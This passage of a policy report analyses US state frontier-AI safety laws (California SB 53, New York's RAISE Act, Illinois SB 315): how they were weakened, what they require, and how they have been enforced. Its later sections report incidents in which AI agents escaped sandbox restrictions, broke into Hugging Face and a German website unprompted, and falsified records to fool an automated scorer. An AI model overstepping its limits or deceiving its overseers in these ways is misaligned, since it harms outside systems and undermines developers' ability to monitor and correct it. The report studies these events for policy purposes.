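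After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group's June 2025 report, by Bommasani and colleagues, favored disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation of developers. Wiener based SB 53 on the report. According to CPO Magazine, he credited the bill's success to working more closely with AI companies and Newsom's office.

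San Francisco Public Press found that SB 53 was at its strongest in July 2025. On August 29, the Assembly's appropriations committee, which decides the fate of bills in secret, advanced it with an amendment that weakened it. Lawmakers made dozens more changes on September 5, a week before the final votes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) says the bill became narrower "to address opposition concerns".

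Lawmakers dropped outside audits from SB 53, which would have started in 2030, even though the governor's own experts had emphasized independent evaluation. They raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which left outside auditors and testers unprotected. Developers would have had to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally, but the revised bill had them send confidential summaries to the state instead. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, preferred its disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

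The July draft of the bill required a developer to report the theft of model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) if it could create a safety risk. After a short edit, the version from September 5 onward required a report only if the theft had resulted in death or injury. Under this final wording, the state may not learn of a theft until someone has been hurt. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that anyone who fully controls a stolen model can train away its safeguards.

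Some changes weakened the bill, but the September amendments also lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophe from 100 to 50. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had questioned the higher figure at a hearing.

It is hard to tell who asked for which changes. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said the changes came out of discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener could not recall many of the details, and his staff said they could not answer questions about individual edits. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reported that a committee had withheld its direct communications with Wiener's office under an exemption that allowed but did not require it to do so.

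### How Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's bill began closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed in June 2025, applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if their computing cost more than $5 million. But it had no shutdown or audit requirements.

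Hochul responded in December by proposing to replace the bill's entire text with SB 53, almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). In *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, the journalist Issie Lapowsky reported that one person who had seen the proposal described the message to legislators as "Take it or leave it", and another saw little difference between the proposal and a veto.

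Legislators won some concessions before Hochul signed the bill on December 19. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), they restored the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and secured a new state office to oversee the law. Developers would also have to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, instead of how they approach it. The signed law left out the release ban, the spending test and the higher fines.

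The table compares the bills. The last column shows the amended text from the New York State Senate, which Hochul signed in March 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
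| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No | No |
| Reportable incidents | Events that raise the risk of critical harm | Mostly events that cause harm | Events that raise the risk of critical harm | Mostly events that cause harm |
| Usual reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
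| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The change in what counts as an incident may matter more than the deadline. The original RAISE Act counted a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as an incident if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. Agents that broke into another company's systems without instructions would probably have qualified. Under the amended text, most incidents count only after someone has died or been injured. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

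Removing the distillation clause also narrowed the law's reach abroad. Lapowsky reports that legislators wrote the clause with DeepSeek in mind, since the company had reportedly trained models on the outputs of larger ones. One source said the removal "let China off the hook." DeepSeek's latest model probably falls well below 10^26 operations.

Hochul complained that the original bill lacked specificity. The text gives her some support, since it required "appropriate safeguards" against "unreasonable risk" without defining either phrase, while the replacement lists ten topics that every large developer's safety framework must cover. But her complaint doesn't explain all of the cuts. A fine of $30 million is as specific as one of $3 million, and the $5 million test for distilled models was clear. The lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, concluded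 that business concerns had seemingly outweighed any wish to restrain AI.

Industry lobbyists made a different argument, that state laws should be uniform so that companies know what to expect, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). A company that already follows California's law can follow an identical one in New York at little extra cost, but for the same reason the New York law would add little safety. As Lapowsky points out, it would mainly let New York's attorney general punish violations too.

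The sponsors still called the result a victory. Assembly member Alex Bores said that it "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". New York's law does go further than SB 53 on the reporting deadline and the new office, but it ended up with the same position as California's on what a developer may release.

### Virginia and Connecticut

The bills that met resistance in Virginia and Connecticut mainly regulated how businesses use AI, so they are weaker evidence of how governors view catastrophic risk. They still help show whether governors objected to a particular design or to new rules in general.

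Virginia's HB 2094 would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to guard against algorithmic discrimination, such as unfair treatment of some groups by hiring software. It passed the state Senate 21 to 19, according to CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed, What's Next*. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24, 2025, and the House upheld the veto nine days later.

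Virginia Governor Youngkin called the bill "burdensome" and cited a goal of helping launch 10,000 startups (Office of the Governor of Virginia, *Governor's Veto*). He also argued that its "rigid framework" could not keep up with AI, that small firms lacked the legal staff to comply, and that existing laws already covered discrimination and privacy (National Law Review, 2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, had made similar points about small businesses and existing law when it asked for a veto in February. By one estimate, the bill would have cost developers nearly $30 million (National Law Review, *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill*, 2025).

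HB 2094 applied to high-risk uses whatever the size of the model, which Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for not doing. Lawyers also saw it as friendlier to business than Colorado's law, according to Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting algorithmic discrimination*. Youngkin still found it too rigid, so a bill designed to meet Newsom's objection could face a different one from Youngkin.

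Virginia has moved cautiously since. In April 2026 Governor Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, signed a bill that directs a state commission to study independent bodies that would verify whether AI systems meet safety standards. It passed 84 to 14 in the House and 40 to 0 in the Senate, according to Fathom (2026), a group that promotes such bodies. Other bills stalled, including one on chatbots and minors. Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026) attributes this to a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, which put more than $800 million at stake for Virginia.

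In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, stopped a bill that would have made companies disclose their use of AI. The Senate passed it in 2025, but the House never took it up after Lamont threatened a veto. He feared that it would damage the state's technology sector, according to the Hartford Business Journal's *What are the new AI laws in Connecticut?* Legislators had also failed to regulate businesses' use of AI the year before.

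Lamont signed a broader law in May 2026, after writing it with the attorney general and Senator James Maroney. It requires chatbot operators to look for signs that a user may be suicidal, and employers to tell people when AI helps decide whether to hire them. It also protects whistleblowers at companies that develop frontier models (Faegre Drinker, *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation*, 2026). Lamont said that the state could no longer wait for Washington (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, 2026).

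Lamont may have changed his position, but the law also came closer to what he wanted. Its hiring rules rely on disclosure. They require no risk assessments, and the law does not address algorithmic discrimination, according to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026).

### What the states and companies do together

In August 2024, the month before the veto, Newsom signed an agreement with Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. It covers teaching AI skills to students and workers, largely through community colleges. Agreements with Google, Microsoft, Adobe and IBM followed in August 2025, while lawmakers were amending SB 53. Those companies promised free training and software for California's schools and public colleges. The agreements are memorandums of understanding, which usually set out intentions and do not bind either side like a contract.

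Most of these companies are not the ones that SB 53 regulates most heavily. San Francisco Public Press lists the companies covered by SB 53 as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, so only Google is in both groups. That makes a direct trade of free training for weaker rules less likely. The others still had an interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells chips to frontier developers and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

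New York's largest project is Empire AI, a consortium of universities that shares a computing center for research. Hochul announced it in January 2024 with more than $400 million in public and private funds, including up to $275 million from the state. Its partners are universities and donors, so it gives AI companies less influence than a joint program with a developer would. The amended RAISE Act exempts Empire AI by name, while the original exempted only universities doing academic research. The exemption probably makes little practical difference, because a research consortium is unlikely to have $500 million in revenue.

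California has a similar plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which appeared in both SB 1047 and SB 53. It is meant for academic researchers, who cannot afford as much computing power as companies use. It could also give the state some technical knowledge that does not come from those companies.

Other governors have made smaller deals. Youngkin had filled a state AI task force with industry experts before his veto and started a job-training program with Google four months after it. Connecticut's 2026 law sets up a partnership with Yale on health care and a "regulatory sandbox" in which companies can develop AI products under state supervision.

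### How well each explanation fits

Jobs and tax revenue are the easiest motive to document, because governors themselves cite the industry's growth. Newsom noted in his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A state watchdog, the Little Hoover Commission, has reported that the industry could add more than $400 billion to California's economy by 2030. Youngkin and Lamont defended their positions by pointing to local technology firms. This doesn't show that the bills would have driven companies away, but a governor might not want to risk it.

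There is also good evidence that lobbying changed the bills. The California committee acknowledged that lawmakers had narrowed SB 53 in response to opponents, and Hochul proposed the California wording that the industry had asked New York to follow. It is less clear that money persuaded the governors. Dayen, writing in *The American Prospect*, reported that Hochul had recently benefited from fundraisers held by the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the RAISE Act, and by the industry group Tech:NYC. But the bill's supporters raised money for Hochul too, and Lapowsky reports that an event held by Bores brought in $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affect decisions.

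The evidence of industry control is mixed. Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's first proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the group preferred some of the original wording. Dayen, however, cites a Tech:NYC representative who wanted the bill to be more like California's. Hochul also amends about one bill in seven and often acts late in the year. In 2023 she waited until December 22 to veto a ban on noncompete agreements that had passed in June, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The timing of the RAISE negotiations is therefore weak evidence of special treatment for AI companies.

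Governors may also rely on companies for knowledge that the state lacks. Anthropic gave technical help on SB 53, and few state employees could have checked every detail of its advice. But Newsom could also draw on the expertise of the working group, whose leaders came from universities and a think tank. If a lack of expertise had been the main problem, SB 53 should have followed the group's advice more closely, but its audit provisions were removed after the group had endorsed independent evaluation.

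National ambition is harder to test because it could have led Newsom either to veto SB 1047 or to sign it, and it explains little without evidence of what his advisers were thinking. Many people consider Newsom a likely presidential candidate, and Hochul was running for reelection in 2026. A governor with such plans might want to avoid angering rich donors, but might also want credit for standing up to technology companies. A survey by the advocacy group TechEquity found that 70% of Californians supported strong AI laws.

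The governors may have meant what they said. Newsom's concern about evidence was reasonable in 2024, and it fits both his decision to sign a milder bill after the experts reported and the request for stronger powers that followed the break-ins of 2026. But public pressure to regulate AI had also grown by then, so a governor mainly following the politics could have done the same. The partnerships are not decisive evidence either way, since Newsom made such agreements shortly before vetoing one safety bill and shortly before signing another.

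The public record shows what changed in each bill and usually when, but rarely who asked for the change or what a governor said in private. Records of the negotiations over SB 53 in August and September 2025 would be the most useful evidence, because they could show whether the governor's office or the Legislature dropped the audit requirement.

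## What do the laws of California, New York and Illinois require?

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It requires a yearly outside audit, which California lawmakers had cut from SB 53 ten months earlier. The rest of the Illinois law mostly copies California's, often word for word, and New York's amended RAISE Act does too.

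The table compares the texts of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 training operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
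| Catastrophe | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | California's wording |
| Report when a model is released | Yes | Yes | Yes, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
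| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Company registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
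| Who can sue for fines | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit a year later |

Illinois's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and incident reporting appears to start then. The statute applies a later date, January 1, 2028, only to the framework and the audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the later date at the head of its list of core duties, which could be read as applying it to all of them.

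### Who has which duties

All three laws distinguish between frontier developers and large frontier developers. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts to train a model above the compute threshold. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above a set threshold in the previous calendar year, so a lab with no sales of its own can qualify if its parent company earns enough.

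Every frontier developer must report safety incidents, publish basic facts about new models and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Only large developers need a safety framework, and the main fines apply only to them. A company with $400 million in revenue that hid an incident would break the law in all three states, but none of the laws sets a fine for it. This could matter for a well-funded startup that trains a very large model before it has much revenue.

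The shared definition of catastrophic risk also requires the harm to come from a single incident, so a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would not count, despite totaling $2 billion. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could find in substantially similar form without a foundation model. A chatbot that repeated a published textbook on pathogens would probably fall under this exception, but one that corrected a novice's lab work might not.

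### A year of compliance

Take a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue in 2028, the first year in which all three laws apply in full.

New York and Illinois require a large developer to keep a current disclosure statement on file. It lists the company's business names, offices, contact people and owners. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more, and everyone who did in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only holders of 50% or more, so many would have no owners to list. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Both states also charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering the law.

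The developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models that its own staff use. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It can also change the framework at any time and has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so a change can take effect before the public knows about it.

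The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies that already publish a system card, a technical document about a new model, can put this information there.

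Every three months the developer sends each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. These summaries could matter a great deal because a company may use a model for months before releasing it. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, but New York's office must agree to any change.

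The public sees much less than the state does. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records laws. Each state will publish, or send to its lawmakers, a yearly report of anonymized, combined information about incidents. These reports will start in 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and by 2029 in Illinois. Because so few companies are large frontier developers, officials may find it hard to describe an incident usefully without revealing which company was involved. Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full versions for five years.

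California and Illinois also protect employees who warn the authorities. The special protections apply to people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a safety researcher would be covered but a salesperson who learned of a risk would not. A large developer must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, with monthly updates on any investigation and quarterly reports to its directors.

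California makes retaliation cases easier for employees to win. Once an employee shows that a protected warning contributed to a firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. The Illinois act has no such rule, but it changed the state's general whistleblower law to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the act in good faith. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so people who work for developers in New York have to rely on other laws.

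### What happens if someone steals a model

Suppose that on March 1, 2028, the same developer discovers that someone has copied the weights of one of its frontier models, and that nobody has been hurt so far. None of the three laws requires the company to report the theft.

In all three states, developers must report a theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only once it has led to death or injury. The exception for models that deceive their developers to escape controls could apply if the model copied itself out, but not if a person stole it. The Illinois statute is narrower than Dougherty's description of it, which said that developers must report incidents that "could cause harm".

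The 24-hour rule does not close this gap. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a theft that has not yet hurt anyone is not a critical safety incident. Property damage is not enough either, unless it amounts to a catastrophe. If thieves used the stolen model to take $200 million from banks, the company would still not have to report anything.

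Now suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, June 5, the company learns that criminals used the stolen model to disable a hospital's computers and that a patient was injured as a result. The theft now counts as an incident in all three states.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1: theft, nobody hurt | No report required | No report required | No report required |
| June 5: company learns of the injury | Report by June 20 | Report by 9 a.m. on June 8 | Report by 9 a.m. on June 8 |
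| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Maximum fine for a first failure to report | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

If patients are still in danger, the company must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The reports can be short. Illinois, for example, asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

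If the company stayed silent in all three states, it could owe up to $3 million, about 13 hours of its revenue. If it had already violated the New York and Illinois laws, the maximum would be $7 million. A court could impose less, depending on how severe the violation is. The laws do not specify whether a long silence counts as one violation or several.

The company may also never learn that it has something to report, in which case the reporting period never begins. A thief can run stolen weights on private computers, where the developer has no record of the model's use. Unless investigators trace the hospital attack to that model, the developer may have no reason to connect the attack to the theft.

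The company could still face legal trouble over the theft before anyone is hurt. If the thieves got in because the company had ignored the security practices in its own framework, the attorney general could seek a fine. Misleading the public about how well it had managed catastrophic risk would be a separate violation. In California and Illinois, the law would also protect an employee on the safety team who told the attorney general about the theft, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

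### Outside audits in Illinois

The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the results. The act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer could audit that developer. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Few organizations are likely to have that experience, so developers may have trouble finding auditors at first.

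The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. But the company can require the auditor to read documents on company premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. In the report, the auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied with the rules, explain any material departures, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff enough authority to carry out the rules. The lead auditor must sign the report.

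The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, release reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Incident reporting is in a different section. An auditor would look at the company's process for identifying and responding to incidents, which the framework must describe, but would not have to check whether the company had reported every incident to the state.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Levi and colleagues note that it must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward. Officials who ask to see the report are entitled only to a redacted version, so Illinois depends on the auditor to catch problems in the redacted parts.

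All three laws have a process for letting developers follow a designated federal rule instead of the state's. California and New York offer this only for incident reporting. Illinois offers it for the whole act, but only if the federal rule requires outside audits at least substantially equivalent to its own.

In 2026, California lawmakers also considered two bills on outside checks of AI. AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 concerns independent verification organizations, which Virginia's state commission is also studying. A registry could help developers find auditors and show the public who does this work, but a listing would not show that an auditor is competent. A verification organization could do more than an Illinois auditor if it judged the AI system itself, since the Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed the act and its own framework. Neither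 bill would make much difference unless developers had a reason to use these auditors or verifiers, and SB 53 as signed does not require them to hire either.

Lawmakers in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar bills on frontier models, but neither state has enacted one. Michigan's 2025 bill, House Bill 4668, would also require yearly outside audits. A bill that added audits or a broader definition of an incident would matter more than a close copy of SB 53, including to people in other states, because developers usually train one model for the whole country and are unlikely to keep separate safety practices for each state.

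### New York's new office

Only New York's law, the RAISE Act, provides for an office whose job is to carry it out. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. California and Illinois gave the work to agencies that also deal with emergencies such as natural disasters.

DIGIT is so new that its first full-time hire was reported on September 21, a little over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1, 2027, to register. Governor Hochul also launched a research center at Binghamton University, part of the state university system, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help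 DIGIT review safety frameworks. The center has $55 million in donations and capital funding (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*).

DIGIT can impose the $1,000 daily penalty for failing to register, after notice and a hearing, but only the attorney general can sue for the larger fines of up to $3 million. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit dedicated to AI enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

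New York's act also allows DIGIT to adopt whatever regulations it needs to carry out the law, a general power that neither SB 53 nor the Illinois act gives its agency. DIGIT proposed rules in November 2026. It may also consider new reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as information about what happens after an incident or a duty to send frameworks directly to the office.

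This power might let New York fix the problem with stolen weights without a new law. DIGIT could add a duty to report any theft, even if nobody had been hurt. A developer might object that the legislature had deliberately limited reportable thefts to those that cause death or injury, and a court would have to decide whether DIGIT could go further. DIGIT would find it much harder to use the same power to limit what models may do, because the act's description of what it may add covers only reporting and publication.

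### What the laws leave to developers

None of the three laws requires a license for a model. New York and Illinois come closest, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement mainly covers the company's owners and contacts rather than what its models can do, and neither act lets officials reject it because a model is dangerous.

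The laws do not set a safety standard either. They list ten topics that a framework must cover but do not specify what the developer must do about each one. For example, a company has to describe the danger thresholds it uses, but it can choose those thresholds itself. It must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards, but the laws do not make any particular standard mandatory. New York's requirement to describe this "in detail" should make frameworks more informative but not stricter.

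The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey, makes a good argument for leaving standards out. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The UK's hacking tests support Bailey's point, since a test that no model could pass in the spring would have been a poor guide to safety by December. But a legislature could tell an agency to set standards and update them regularly, so fast progress is a stronger argument against fixed rules than against standards in general.

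None of the laws forbids a developer to release a dangerous model. A developer can publish its transparency report when it releases the model, so officials may learn the results of its risk assessments at the same time as the public. No agency has to approve those results. If a developer promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of danger and then does so, it breaks the law and could be fined. A developer that has made no such promise can disclose the danger and release the model.

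## Have these laws worked so far?

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, so nearly all the evidence comes from there. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, and Illinois's audits start a year later.

Lawmakers meant these laws to produce evidence about AI risks, hold companies to their safety promises and give the state early warning. California's SB 53 has had mixed results. Developers have published fuller safety frameworks, and a watchdog group has used them to accuse OpenAI of breaking its promises. But there is no public record of a fine under the law, and state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

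### What developers have published

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed. But it concluded that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes the final decision.

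The available scores mostly describe companies' safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for their frameworks, and Meta and xAI a D+. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, and the highest score, Anthropic's, was about a third of the maximum. Both sets of criteria go well beyond SB 53's requirements, so a low score does not mean that a company would have broken the law. The scores are most useful as a baseline for later comparisons.

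A longer framework can also contain weaker promises. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangers, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported. SB 53 allows this if the company publishes the change and its reasons. The law may give companies a reason to promise less because it makes their promises binding, though competition alone could have had the same effect.

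Changes to safety frameworks can be hard to follow. Anthropic revised its compliance framework three times between March and July 2026, according to a changelog reproduced in *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to such frameworks. The March version changed the risk tiers in all four risk categories. The June version changed the thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons, and the July version changed the automated AI research threshold again.

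The changelog included a short reason for each change, such as matching the threshold more closely to the threat. But when the researchers collected the documents, the site no longer hosted the earlier versions. Readers could see that Anthropic had changed the threshold for automated AI research, but they needed a saved copy of the old version to tell whether the new threshold was stricter.

### Holding companies to their promises

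In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and its framework required special safeguards for such models to prevent behavior such as deception or sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

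OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not think the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

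OpenAI may have been right about what its framework meant, but it gave that interpretation of its own rule in a safety report released with the model, just as the rule started to matter. A company that writes its own standard can leave the wording open enough to argue later about what it requires.

The second accusation concerned a framework that OpenAI published in May to meet legal requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The Midas Project found no such tiers in OpenAI's reports on its next three major releases, the last of which was GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

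OpenAI had assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control. The company said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53. It may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but an outsider could not check this. But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, so OpenAI would still have to show that its reports met that requirement. If a court found three violations, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

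In July, safety experts also raised the possibility that the models that attacked Hugging Face may have crossed a limit in OpenAI's own safety policies (Nolan, 2026). If they did, and OpenAI failed to take the steps its framework required, that could be a more serious violation than a missing rating.

These disputes are evidence that SB 53 has had some effect. Before 2026, a company accused of breaking a safety promise could reply that the promise was voluntary. But enforcement depends heavily on outsiders. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), warning that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance and would rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny investigating OpenAI, so the lack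 of a public case does not prove that officials ignored the complaint.

### Did companies have to report the break-ins?

Jonathan Snow, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

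The legal question is less clear-cut than Snow's answer suggests. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, such as an injury. The Hugging Face attack could qualify only as the fourth kind, which has three conditions. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that the attack might meet some of them but would have trouble meeting all three. The table draws on their analysis and the outside investigators' later findings.

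| Condition | Why the attack might qualify | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Agents escaped OpenAI's restrictions, and some falsified records of what they had done | The agents mostly seemed to want to fool the automated scorer, not people |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit that behavior | OpenAI was testing whether models could exploit specified weaknesses, not whether they would deceive it | OpenAI was deliberately testing hacking ability, with safeguards off |
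| The incident showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents joined a real attack that nobody had ordered | The damage was limited and nobody was hurt |

KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading is probably too broad, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself. The argument for deception also grew stronger after Snow testified, when the outside investigators published their evidence of falsified records in late August. The third condition is still the hardest to meet.

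OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack on July 21, five days after Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in. If SB 53 had applied, a report to the state that day would probably have been on time, because the law allows 15 days from discovery and OpenAI says it learned of its agents' role only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but there is no public record of a formal report under SB 53.

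Other incidents took longer to become public. In May, OpenAI agents hijacked a German website, but the public learned of it from Reuters at least three months later. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had entered outside systems, and SB 53 did not require reports of those incidents either, according to Mission Local.

Under SB 53, the state got little early warning of the most serious incidents so far. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, about two months before the Hugging Face attack, but it let outside investigators examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. If the law had required companies to report near misses, the state might have learned of this activity in May. But officials would also have received many minor reports and might have missed the important one.

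Senator Wiener believes that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack. That is plausible because SB 1047 covered some events that raised the risk of harm before anyone was hurt, but the state would still have had to show that this attack raised that risk. OpenAI has moved closer to Wiener's view of reporting. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

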